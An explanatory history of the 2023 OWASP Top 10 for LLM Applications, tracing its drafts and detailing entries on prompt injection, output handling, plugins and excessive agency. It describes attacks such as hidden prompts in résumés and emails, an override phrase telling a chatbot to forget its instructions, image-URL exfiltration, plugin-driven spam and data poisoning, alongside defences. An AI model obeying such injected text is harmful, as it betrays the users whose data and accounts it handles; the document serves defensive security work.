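# The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications: how it was founded and its first edition of 2023

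## OWASP, Steve Wilson and the first draft of spring 2023

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of ten security weaknesses in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Volunteers led by Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote it in 2023 for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The first edition consists of version 1.0, released on 1 August 2023, and version 1.1, released on 16 October with the same ten entries in the same order. The entries run from prompt injection, ranked first, to model theft, ranked tenth, and each has a description, examples, preventive measures and attack scenarios. Three drafts came before version 1.0. Wilson produced the first, v0.1, on his own in the spring of 2023, largely with ChatGPT.

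### OWASP and its list for the web

OWASP began as the Open Web Application Security Project, and its best-known publication is a Top 10 for web applications. OWASP's developer guide describes the list as an attempt to identify the most important threats to web applications and rank them by importance and severity. Volunteers revise it every few years. When Wilson started work, the current edition was from 2021, which ranked broken access control (users reaching data or functions they should not) first and injection third.

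Wilson's history of the LLM project misdates the first OWASP web list. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book, he writes that Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP, wrote the list in 2001, but it appeared in January 2003. Williams, who then ran the firm Aspect Security, posted the press release to a mailing list late on Sunday 12 January, with a note that it would go out at ten the next morning. The release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003), presents the report as new that day. Three weeks later, Dyck (2003) covered it for the trade paper eWeek in *Top 10 Web App Vulnerabilities*. Wilson was probably thinking of the founding of OWASP itself, since the 2021 edition of the list marked the organisation's twentieth year.

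OWASP calls the web Top 10 "primarily an awareness document", which teaches developers what tends to go wrong. A standard must also let an assessor check whether a particular program meets each requirement, and several items on the web list do not allow this. Insecure design, for instance, is a fault in a program's plan that most kinds of testing cannot find. An assessor can learn whether a company's logging and monitoring work in practice only from interviews and records of past incidents. OWASP therefore discourages vendors from claiming that their tools cover the whole Top 10, "because it's simply untrue".

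For testing, OWASP publishes a separate document, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements that a tester can check one by one. CISOPlus' *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes three levels of assurance for different levels of risk, and adds that even this standard is voluntary guidance, not a certification. Many organisations have nonetheless treated the Top 10 as the standard since 2003. Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had put a warning at the front: "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such." He said people still used it as one because ten items look manageable. The LLM list is not a standard either, but it is easy to mistake for one, since OWASP describes it in the project's code repository as a "standard awareness document".

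### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one piece at a time. An LLM application is the ordinary software around the model, and it controls what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out.

In an email assistant, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "help the user manage their inbox and keep answers short". The user then asks for a summary of this morning's messages. The application fetches the messages, which are outside content written by people whom neither the developer nor the user controls. It combines the system prompt, the request and the messages into one long text and sends that to the model. The model's answer may be a summary, which the application displays, or a request to use a plugin, the 2023 word for an extension through which a model calls other software.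 If the user has asked the assistant to delete the newsletters, the model's answer names the delete function and the messages to delete, and the application passes this command to the mail server. The mail server is a backend system that existed before the assistant, and it carries out valid commands whether or not a language model composed them.

Most of this is familiar to a web developer, including the mail server, but the long text in the middle is new because it mixes the developer's instructions with sentences from strangers. Version 1.1 of the list, OWASP (2023), includes a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions, and the plugin deletes the user's emails.

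In early 2023 a developer who wanted to build such an assistant safely had little guidance. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and companies were already rushing similar features into their products. Wilson recalls in the O'Reilly chapter that there was plenty of academic work on AI security in general, but he found very little organised research on LLMs. The reading list he attached to the project's announcement gave newcomers twelve resources, mostly news articles and blog posts, with titles such as "Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks" and "Here's how anyone can Jailbreak ChatGPT with these top 4 methods". A patient reader could learn a good deal from them, but nobody had checked them against each other or worked out which dangers mattered most.

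In a June 2023 interview, The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, Wilson used the history of the web to argue for starting with a list. The first web applications were very insecure, he said, because hardly anyone worried about attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. Once OWASP had named the common problems, companies could train people to avoid them, and toolmakers could write programs that searched for them. LLM security had not reached that point, and Wilson called it "a research problem, not a product development problem". Nobody could automate the search for flaws until people had some agreement on what the flaws were.

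### How Wilson made v0.1

Wilson was then chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in applications. He was an experienced engineer who had worked on Java at Sun Microsystems and on the Oracle database, but by his own account he took up security only when he joined Contrast, two and a half years before the interview. He became interested in it after the security team at his previous employer brought in new scanners that produced a thousand tickets against his product, almost all of them false alarms. His colleague Williams was Contrast's co-founder and chief technology officer.

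The three accounts of the draft differ slightly. On The Application Security Podcast, Wilson said that he had done "a bunch of research", written a top 10 "just for fun" and sent it to Williams, feeling rather embarrassed. Williams replied that it was better than what people usually start with and that Wilson should propose it to OWASP as a project. Wilson did not mention ChatGPT in this part of the story. After the release of version 1.0, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* that Wilson "worked alone on version 0.1 over one weekend" because there was no comprehensive resource.

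Of the three accounts, only the book describes how Wilson made the draft. He collected papers and blog posts and had ChatGPT summarise them. He then gave it a few entries from the current web Top 10 as examples and asked it to generate a similar list for LLMs. He thought the result looked interesting and sent it to Williams. "I didn't tell Jeff that my list was primarily machine generated," he writes in the O'Reilly chapter. He wanted to know whether Williams, who wrote the original list, would find it novel and worth pursuing.

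All three accounts could be true, since Wilson could have worked alone for a weekend while using ChatGPT. But readers of the first two would assume that he drafted from his own knowledge, and the book corrects that impression. I trust the book most on this point because it is the only account that makes his authorship look less impressive.

Williams read the draft blind and judged it honestly, and he knew the genre better than almost anyone. But ChatGPT had been given entries from the web list he created as a pattern, so his finding the draft promising showed mainly that it had the form of a Top 10. His approval did not establish that these were the ten most important weaknesses or that they were in the right order, and Wilson describes no count of incidents or other measurement in his account of the work.

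### The ten items

The fullest contemporary account of the draft's text comes from CSO Online, a trade publication for security managers, and the security company ReversingLabs published a shorter one with comments from Wilson. The draft had these ten items, in this order:

| | Item | Meaning | Familiar from web security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injections | An attacker words a prompt so that the model ignores its earlier instructions | A new form of an old family, injection |
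| 2 | Data leakage | The model reveals confidential information in its answers | Yes, though leaks of memorised training data are new |
| 3 | Inadequate sandboxing | The developer fails to isolate the model from sensitive systems | Yes |
| 4 | Unauthorized code execution | An attacker uses a prompt to run commands on the underlying system | The result is familiar, the route is new |
| 5 | Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | An attacker makes the application send requests to internal services that outsiders cannot reach | Yes |
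| 6 | Overreliance on LLM-generated content | People act on the model's output without checking it | No |
| 7 | Inadequate AI alignment | The model's objectives and behaviour do not fit the intended use | No |
| 8 | Insufficient access controls | People can use the model, or functions behind it, without permission | Yes |
| 9 | Improper error handling | Error messages give away details that help an attacker | Yes |
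| 10 | Training data poisoning | An attacker tampers with training data to plant backdoors or biases | No |

A web developer would have recognised about half of the draft list. ReversingLabs noted that data leakage, SSRF and access controls were closely related to items on OWASP's lists for web applications and for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other). Error handling and sandboxing are equally old concerns. Wilson also stressed the continuity, telling ReversingLabs that injection attacks had topped the classic list for many years. That was true of earlier editions but not of the 2021 one.

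Items 3, 4 and 5 overlap heavily, since all three concern a model with too much access. Poor sandboxing allows an attacker to run commands and send forged requests, among other things. In the attack examples that CSO Online reported, a crafted prompt makes the model extract secrets from a database (item 3), open a reverse shell, which is a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the machine (item 4), or contact an internal service (item 5). The preventive measures also repeat, with "strict" or "rigorous" input validation listed against prompt injection, code execution and SSRF. This repetition is what one would expect if a program had reused the format of the web list for each of the ten items, though human committees also write repetitive lists.

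Input validation was also weaker advice for an LLM than for a database. SQL has a fixed grammar, so a filter can recognise database commands in a form field, but a malicious prompt is written in ordinary language. Wilson made this point on The Application Security Podcast in June. He added that he had hoped one of the experts joining the project would have a firm answer, but none of them did.

Overreliance and alignment fit least well with the rest of the list, since neither needs an attacker. The draft illustrated overreliance with a company that has an LLM write its security reports and then makes critical decisions based on wrong data. Chris Hughes, co-founder of the security firm Aquia, told ReversingLabs that overreliance was not necessarily a direct technical vulnerability but was among the most pertinent risks on the list. The alignment item described an assistant for system administrators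 that runs harmful commands because its objectives are badly set, and the draft advised developers to ensure that "reward functions and training data" matched the desired outcome. A company that trains its own model can follow this advice, but most of the list's intended readers were building on someone else's model, through an interface that gave them no access to its reward function or original training data. According to Wilson, who had begun to speak of "AI safety" as much as of security, what counts as a vulnerability in this field became one of the hottest arguments in the working group.

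### Approval and announcement

OWASP's board approved the project in May 2023. The project's GitHub repository dates from 16 May (OWASP, 2023). Wilson announced the project on 23 May, describing it as "just approved", and invited anyone interested to a video call on 31 May.

News of the draft spread faster than the project developed. On 29 May, two days before that call, Divinsky (2023) went through the items one by one in *OWASP Top 10 LLM risks*, on the blog of the security company Vulcan Cyber, but noted that the list was not final. CSO Online reported that OWASP "has published the top 10 most critical vulnerabilities" in LLM applications, with their impact, ease of exploitation and prevalence. It repeatedly attributed the content to OWASP, although at that stage one man had drawn up the ranking with a machine's help. Wilson later called v0.1 a "straw man", a draft put up for others to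 knock down, and OWASP (2023) kept only half of its entries in the next draft, after hundreds of volunteers had joined.

Someone also tried to recruit researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The invitation was a post titled *New reference standard on LLM application security started* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about risks from advanced AI. The post gave two reasons to take part. Alignment researchers could bring their expertise to the security community and to the writing of standards. They could also learn from people with long experience of writing standards, and pick up their "security mindset" and knowledge of vulnerabilities. The person who posted it had found no mention of the project on that forum or on the Alignment Forum, where much of the field's technical discussion takes place.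 The post received a score of five and no comments.

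## How volunteers turned the draft into versions 1.0 and 1.1

Wilson's group gave itself eight weeks to replace his draft with its own list. In June he told ReversingLabs that the members wanted to be "very aggressive" about getting a first version out. They took just under nine weeks, from the first call on 31 May to the release of version 1.0 on 1 August. In that time the members proposed entries, voted on them and published ten as v0.5. They then reworked the entries in small teams, published the result as v0.9 and asked the public for comments one last time.

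### Who took part

Anyone could join. OWASP invited people to enter the project's channel on Slack, a chat service, or to work on its wiki on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On the project's GitHub page, OWASP also encouraged outsiders to send in suggestions and corrections. The invitations set no requirement of experience. Wilson had expected ten or 15 people, but 260 had signed up by June, and the group grew with each release:

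| Stage | Date | Members | Active contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | June 2023 | 260 | not stated |
| v0.5 | 1 July | over 370 | over 100 |
| v0.9 | July | over 440 | over 125 |
| Version 1.0 | 1 August | nearly 500 | over 125 |

In version 1.0, OWASP (2023) credited the list to "an international team of nearly 500 experts". Wilson gave almost the same number in Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) for the people in the project's main Slack channel. The "experts" were therefore probably everyone who had joined the channel, including those who only read the messages. About a quarter of them joined after v0.5, by which time the group had already settled nine of the ten subjects.

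The number of active contributors is a better guide to how many people did the work, though it is approximate. OWASP put it at over 125 in version 1.0, and two days later *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* (Paganini, 2023) put it at over 130. Both figures are minimums, so they do not conflict. The credits at the back of version 1.0 list only about 80 names. They include employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, IBM, Cisco and Cohere, a company that makes language models. They also include Kai Greshake, whose work on indirect prompt injection is cited in the first entry. Nobody in the credits gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, although ChatGPT and its plugins were the group's most common examples.

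### Proposals and votes

For about a month, the members brainstormed and drafted possible entries. According to version 1.0, they proposed 43 distinct threats, while Infosecurity Magazine reported "over 45". OWASP's exact figure is more likely to be right, and the reporter could have counted overlapping proposals separately. Members seem to have written each proposal as a separate GitHub file under their own name. The supply chain entry in v0.5 still links to one of these files, on insecure plugins, by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos.

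The members then cut the proposals to ten through "multiple rounds of voting". OWASP wrote almost nothing else about the votes in version 1.0. It did not say how many rounds there were, how many people voted, or whether everyone in the Slack channel had a vote or only the active contributors. It also did not say whether voters picked ten proposals or scored them all, or whether they also voted on the order. Without vote totals, nobody outside the group can tell whether prompt injection won easily or how close the eleventh proposal came to making the list.

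The members also had little time to deliberate. Wilson told ReversingLabs that "one of our biggest challenges is going to be generating consensus" among more than 200 people from different fields, but v0.5 appeared only 31 days after the first call. If the brainstorming lasted a month, the members must have voted and written entries while proposals were still coming in, unless OWASP counted the month from the announcement on 23 May.

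OWASP ran the next round more openly. It published a timetable for the second edition with separate votes on the existing entries, new entries and the ranking (OWASP, 2024). By July 2024 it had also posted the raw voting results on GitHub, according to the project's newsletter (OWASP, 2024). Wilson had expected from the start that later lists would draw more on data from real breaches, as other OWASP lists do. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said it was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data (OWASP, 2026).

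### From v0.1 to v0.5

Version 0.5 dates from 1 July 2023, although the web address of its announcement contains a date in May. OWASP (2023) gave 1 July as the publication date of every entry in the document, and the security company Trend Micro, which analysed the draft that summer, gave the same date. The announcement also places the founding of the project five weeks earlier, and OWASP (2023) announced the founding on 23 May, which puts v0.5 around the end of June.

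Wilson called v0.5 a "preview", and it reads like one. It is 14 pages long, with a page for each entry, and the entries are uneven. The description of denial of service is a single sentence, while the entry on training data poisoning has seven preventive measures. But the list had changed a great deal since the spring:

| v0.1 (spring) | v0.5 (1 July) | Version 1.0 (1 August) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt injections | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
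| 2 Data leakage | LLM07 Data Leakage | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 3 Inadequate sandboxing | Dropped | – |
| 4 Unauthorized code execution | Only as a consequence of other entries, chiefly LLM02 | Only as a consequence, chiefly of LLM02 and LLM07 |
| 5 Server-side request forgery | Only as a consequence of LLM02 | Only as a consequence of LLM02 |
| 6 Overreliance on LLM-generated content | LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Overreliance |
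| 7 Inadequate AI alignment | Dropped | – |
| 8 Insufficient access controls | LLM06 Permission Issues (probable match) | Part of LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
| 9 Improper error handling | Dropped | – |
| 10 Training data poisoning | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning |
| – | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |
| – | LLM04 Denial of Service | LLM04 Model Denial of Service |
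| – | LLM05 Supply Chain | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| – | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM08 Excessive Agency |
| – | LLM10 Insecure Plugins | Part of LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
| – | – | LLM10 Model Theft |

OWASP announced that the group had kept half of the original entries and that the other half of v0.5 was new. Four of the five kept entries are obvious from their names: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and data poisoning. The fifth is probably access controls, since no other match brings the total to five. The match is loose, because the v0.1 entry covered people using a model without permission, whereas Permission Issues in v0.5 covered plugins acting without permission.

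OWASP gave no reasons for the removals, but judging by the new entries, the group seems to have organized the list by faults more than by damage. Code execution and request forgery are results of an attack, and v0.1 did not identify the mistake that makes them possible. The new entry Insecure Output Handling describes that mistake, which is passing the model's output to other software without checking it. A developer can prevent both kinds of attack by fixing it in one place. Organizing the list this way also removed much of the repetition in Wilson's draft.

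A similar change may explain why alignment was dropped from the list. Under v0.5, the draft's badly aligned assistant for system administrators would count as Excessive Agency, which covers harmful actions by a model whatever the cause. The advice is instead to limit what the model may do, which developers can do even with someone else's model. OWASP may have left out sandboxing and error handling because, as it wrote in its introduction to version 1.0, it did not want simply to repeat its other lists.

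Parts of the dropped entries remained. The entry on data poisoning still recommends sandboxing, and in v0.5 it refers readers to "LLM03:2023 - Inadequate Sandboxing", an item that no longer existed. In an attack scenario for plugins, the attacker uses error messages to learn about the system. In October, the PDF of version 1.1 still linked to the old web pages on sandboxing, access control and error handling.

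The order changed as well. Training data poisoning rose from tenth place to third, and data leakage fell from second to seventh. Insecure output handling, which had not been on the list, entered in second place. OWASP did not explain these changes in v0.5.

### The sub-teams and v0.9

After v0.5, the contributors divided into ten sub-teams, one for each entry. OWASP (2023) reported in the introduction to v0.9 that each team had at least 12 experts. Ten teams of 12 make 120 places, and the project had about 125 active contributors, so either almost all of them sat on exactly one team, or some sat on several and others on none.

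The teams expanded the document from 14 pages to 39, and Excessive Agency from one example to six. The most important change was to the prompt injection entry. In v0.5 the group had still recommended "robust input validation" to filter out malicious prompts, as Wilson's draft had done. v0.9 dropped that measure and explained that a model does not separate instructions from outside data, so developers have "no fully reliable way to prevent an attack" inside the model. Wilson had hoped for a firm answer, and the entry now gave one by advising developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to limit the damage from outside the model, for example by having the user approve each deletion of an email.

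According to OWASP, the group also merged two entries "based on valuable expert feedback" and added one that had narrowly missed inclusion in v0.5. OWASP did not name the entries, but comparing the drafts shows that Insecure Plugin Design replaced Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins. The new entry reuses two examples from Permission Issues, a plugin that treats all of the model's text as the user's own and an attacker who sends an obscene message to everyone on Slack. It also reuses two from Insecure Plugins, a plugin that accepts a complete web address and one that accepts a raw database query.

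The new entry, Model Theft, covered the copying of a company's proprietary model and took last place. Merging two other entries made room for it. Those two overlapped, since both concerned plugins that accept whatever the model sends them without checking it, but it is unclear whether the group merged them for that reason, to make space, or both. Version 0.9 labels Model Theft "First Published: July 1st, 2023", like every other entry, but this date is wrong because the entry was not in the document of 1 July.

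### The release and its first official readers

OWASP called v0.9 its release candidate and asked for final comments. Version 1.0, published on 1 August as a full PDF and a shorter set of slides, kept the same ten entries in the same order. The editors cut the text to 33 pages and corrected the definition of Insecure Output Handling, which v0.9 still described as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability". That definition was too narrow, because unchecked output can do harm without any injected prompt. In one of version 1.0's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot to delete every table in a database, and the application runs the command the model writes.

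Public bodies had started to cite the list before it was finished. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services referred to v0.5 in a July 2023 advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector. That draft was at most a month old at the time, and the group changed its list of entries before the end of July. The magazine also reported that US intelligence services mentioned the list in a research project on LLMs one day after its official launch. These early citations suggest that there was little else to cite.

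Wilson told the magazine that he wanted regulators and standards bodies to build on the list, whether for laws such as the EU's AI Act or the voluntary measures the US government was encouraging. Sotiropoulos said the group would love feedback from the US standards institute NIST, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He added that the announcement had received 30,000 views and 200 reposts on its first day.

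Security researchers also took to the list quickly. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and several of its employees had worked on the list. In its annual survey that autumn, 62 per cent of responding hackers said they would specialise in the LLM Top 10, according to the project's October newsletter, OWASP (2023). The respondents were stating an intention, and they earn money by finding whatever kinds of flaws companies will pay for.

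### Version 1.1

When version 1.0 came out, the core members were planning a light update within days and a second version in early 2024. Ads Dawson of Cohere led the update, which took until 16 October. According to the September newsletter, OWASP (2023), the volunteers first corrected typos, grammar and inconsistencies in a sprint, a short period of work with a fixed goal. In a second sprint they collected amendments from the community through GitHub, and the leads for each entry then drafted the changes. By the end the team had closed 55 reported issues and 17 pull requests, which are proposed edits to the text.

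Version 1.1 also has a diagram, drawn by Mike Finch of HackerOne, that shows how data moves through a hypothetical LLM application and where each of the ten entries applies. A developer who knows their own system but not the list can start from the part they are building. In the same weeks, Jason Ross, who looked after the project's style, asked whether the ten items were "vulnerabilities" or "risks". OWASP's board meanwhile promoted the project from Incubator to Lab status, a rank for projects that have produced something of value that OWASP has reviewed.

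In the October newsletter OWASP described version 1.1 as a matter of typos, grammatical errors and inconsistencies. The changes went further than that, as a comparison with the text of version 1.0 shows:

| Entry | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Four preventive measures | A fifth, periodic checks of input and output by hand; a new scenario in which an attacker extracts the system prompt |
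| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | A component "blindly accepts" the model's output | Insufficient checking of output before it goes to other components; a new paragraph separates the entry from Overreliance |
| LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | Tampering with data or the fine-tuning process | Tampering with data at any of three stages: pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (turning text into numbers) |
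| LLM04 Model Denial of Service | Hypothetical scenarios only | Adds an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, where an attacker used a leaked administrator's token to change usage limits |
| LLM09 Overreliance | People or systems depend on a model without enough oversight | A model gives false information in an authoritative manner, and people or systems trust it |

The change to Overreliance matters most. Under the earlier wording, a newspaper that printed a model's articles unread would have been overreliant even if every article was correct, whereas under the later wording the problem can arise only when the model gets something wrong. The editors also cut the examples from five to two and added "security breach" to the possible harms, which brought the entry closer to the rest of the list. Anyone who quotes a definition from the first edition should therefore give the version.

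The revision also introduced at least one mistake. The Model Theft entry now lists a recommendation to keep all models in a central registry as an example of the vulnerability.

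## The entries on prompt injection, output handling, plugins and agency

Four of the ten entries deal with models that read untrusted text and can act on it. Prompt Injection (LLM01) covers text that misleads the model. Insecure Output Handling (LLM02) covers the failure to check the model's output, and Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07) covers the extensions that the model calls. Excessive Agency (LLM08) covers how much the developer allows the model to do. The four are easy to confuse because a single attack can involve all of them.

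### LLM01: Prompt Injection

In version 1.1, OWASP defines prompt injection as manipulating a model through crafted input so that it carries out the attacker's intentions. In the direct form, the attacker types the input. They might tell a support chatbot to forget all previous instructions and search private records. OWASP also calls this form "jailbreaking", though many people use that word only for getting a model to produce content its maker forbids.

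In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or file that someone else's model later processes. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a job applicant hides a prompt in a résumé. When a recruiter uses a model to judge whether the applicant is a good candidate, the prompt makes the model answer yes, whatever else the résumé contains. The prompt can be invisible to a human reader, as long as the model can process it. OWASP compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

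The research on indirect injection was only months old when the volunteers wrote the entry. OWASP cites *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a February 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues on using the technique to compromise real applications. It also cites two of Greshake's web posts, including one about injecting prompts into a résumé, which is probably the source of the scenario. Three more references are to the security blog Embrace The Red, which had described attacks through ChatGPT's plugins.

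A developer can protect a database with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database never reads the data as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs in 2026 that models have no equivalent, because instructions and data "share one channel". The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one long text. The developer can mark where the email begins, but the model has only learned a tendency to respect such marks, which a cleverly worded email may overcome. OWASP therefore writes that for prompt injection there is "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM".

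Most of OWASP's recommended measures work outside the model. The developer gives the model its own access tokens and only the access its task needs. The application asks the user before it performs a privileged operation, such as sending or deleting an email. OWASP also advises developers to label untrusted content, for example with ChatML, a format that marks the source of each piece of text for OpenAI's models. Labels are weaker protection than the other two measures because they work only if the model follows them.

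OWASP also advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted user, and warns that a manipulated model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. When an application asks the user to approve an email, it therefore has to show the real recipient and text, because a manipulated model can describe them falsely.

### LLM02: Insecure Output Handling

Insecure Output Handling is the failure to check a model's output before other software receives it. OWASP treated it as a form of prompt injection in the drafts, but version 1.1 defines it as an application fault that exists whether or not anyone has attacked the model.

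The damage depends on where the output goes:

- **A browser** may run it. If the model's answer contains JavaScript and the application puts the answer into a web page unchanged, the visitor's browser executes the code. This is cross-site scripting, a familiar web attack.
- **A shell**, the program that carries out typed commands on a computer, will treat the output as a command. The result can be remote code execution.
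- **A database** will run whatever valid query the model has written, including one that deletes every table.

The remedies are also familiar from web security. OWASP tells developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its output before a backend system acts on it. Output for a browser needs encoding, which replaces characters with a special meaning in code so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. Unchecked output does more harm if the model has greater privileges than the person using it. For example, a customer who cannot delete a record could ask the chatbot to do it.

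The editors left one trace of the old definition in version 1.1. In the cross-site scripting scenario, the application displays the model's JavaScript without sanitizing it, but OWASP blames "insufficient validation of prompts". By OWASP's own definition, the fault was the missing check on the output. A developer who took the scenario literally would try to filter malicious prompts instead of checking the output.

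### LLM07: Insecure Plugin Design

In 2023 the model's output often went to a plugin. The model calls plugins on its own during a conversation, and the application may have no control over the call if another company hosts the model. OWASP wrote the plugin entry for people who create plugins and covered the risks of installing other people's plugins in LLM05. The entry combines two earlier ones and still describes two kinds of fault.

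One weakness in plugins is free-text input. According to OWASP, plugins are likely to accept unchecked text from the model because the model can handle only a limited amount of text. In one scenario, a weather plugin accepts a web address, to which the model adds the user's query. An attacker supplies the address of their own site, and the plugin returns text the attacker wrote, which the model then reads. A safer plugin would accept a place and a date in separate fields, check both and build the address itself. In another scenario, a plugin that searches stored data accepts a complete connection string, and an attacker can reach other people's data by changing the names in it.

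The other fault is weak authorization. A plugin may accept requests from other plugins without checking them and treat every request as if it came from the user. OWASP describes a code management plugin that follows a hidden instruction from an outside source, transfers ownership of the user's repositories and locks the user out. OWASP recommends proper authentication, keys that let authorization depend on how a request reached the plugin, and manual confirmation of sensitive actions.

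### LLM08: Excessive Agency

A plugin can check everything it receives and still have more power than the application needs. Excessive Agency is the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or ambiguous output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model produce it. Injection is one possible cause. OWASP also names hallucination, a malicious plugin, a badly written but harmless prompt and a poorly performing model. It traces the weakness to one or more of three root causes:

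- **Excessive functionality.** A developer wants the model to read documents, but the chosen plugin can also change and delete them. Or the developer tried out a plugin, replaced it with a better one and never removed the first.
- **Excessive permissions.** A plugin that only has to read a database logs in with an account that can also add, change and delete records. Another fetches one user's files through an account that can open everyone's.
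- **Excessive autonomy.** A plugin deletes the user's documents without asking for confirmation.

OWASP advises against open-ended functions. If an application needs to save text to a file, a plugin that only writes files is much less risky than one that runs shell commands, which would let the model run any other command too. OWASP also tells developers to have the downstream system, such as the mail server or database, decide whether an action is allowed, rather than rely on a model that an attacker may have fooled.

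### How the four differ

In an email assistant, the four weaknesses could look like this:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | The model follows a stranger's instructions | An incoming message tells the assistant to forward invoices | Limit what a fooled model can do |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | The application passes on output unchecked | The summary contains code, which the browser runs | Validate and encode the output |
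| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | The plugin accepts any text and trusts its source | The mail plugin obeys a free-text command without checking who gave it | Separate, checked fields and proper authorization |
| LLM08 Excessive Agency | The model can do more than its task requires | An assistant built to summarise mail can also send it | Remove functions, permissions or autonomy |

The entries sometimes overlap. One of OWASP's examples of excessive functionality, a plugin that should run a single shell command but fails to block others, could equally be listed under Insecure Plugin Design.

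A plugin with no faults of its own shows the difference between LLM07 and LLM08 most clearly. Suppose an email plugin's send function has separate fields for recipient, subject and text, checks each one and requires a login. Spam would still pass every check, because a spam message is a valid email. The remaining mistake, which falls under LLM08, is that the assistant could send mail at all.

### The email assistant that sends spam

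OWASP's entry on agency gives the example of a developer who builds a personal assistant to summarise incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chose can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions. When the assistant reads it, the model follows the instructions and tells the plugin to send spam from the user's mailbox.

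OWASP offers three fixes, any of which would interrupt the attack. The first is a plugin that can only read mail. The model may still generate a request to send a message, but the plugin has no function for sending one.

The second fix is a read-only login. The assistant connects to the mail service through OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account, in this case permission only to read mail. The plugin may still contain a send function, but the mail service rejects any request to send. This protects the user even if the developer has overlooked a function or a later update adds one.

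With the third fix, the assistant keeps both the function and the permission, but the user has to review each draft and press "send". Of the three fixes, only this one suits an assistant that is meant to write emails. It is also the least reliable, because someone who approves fifty drafts a day may stop reading them.

OWASP treats rate limiting separately, as a way to reduce the damage. If the mail interface allows 20 messages an hour, the attacker can send only 20 spam messages in the first hour instead of thousands, which gives the user or the provider time to notice. A limit would not stop an attacker who needs only one message, for example to have a confidential contract forwarded to them.

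None of these measures prevents prompt injection. An injection can still make a read-only assistant give the user a false summary or even leak data. In one attack that OWASP describes under LLM01, hidden text makes the model insert an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the summary to the attacker's server. An email assistant that displays images in its answers could leak private messages in the same way, so its developer also needs to check the output.

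### Why injection came first and plugins seventh

John Sotiropoulos, one of the core members, told Infosecurity Magazine in 2023 that prompt injection came first because everyone who uses an LLM faces it, whichever model they choose and whatever they do with it. He said Insecure Plugin Design came lower because it affects only applications that have plugins. According to the magazine, the group judged how critical a weakness was by its sophistication and its relevance to the way people use LLM tools.

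Sotiropoulos's reasoning is based mainly on how many developers have a problem, and much less on how severe its effects are. A chatbot without plugins can give a harmful answer, but it cannot empty a mailbox. The same reasoning could explain why Excessive Agency ranked only eighth, since it also concerns models that can act on other systems. This was a fair way to rank weaknesses in summer 2023, when many applications only produced text, but it meant the ranking would become outdated as soon as developers connected their models to more tools.

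### Testing the ranking against incidents

OWASP first used incident data for the 2026 edition. It published that edition on 3 August and described its research as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents" (OWASP, 2026). Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. Classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, found enough detail in 6,639 of them (86 per cent). The members' vote made up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders explained that a single noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

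Prompt injection stayed first only because of the vote. By incident count alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The weighting must have involved more than averaging places. An entry that was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data would have had a weighted average of 3.5 at best. Sensitive Information Disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as the one entry on which vote and data fully agree. If it came second in both, its average would have been 2, which would have put it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may have combined scores, so that a large lead in the vote counted for more than one place, or it may have made an allowance for prompt injection.

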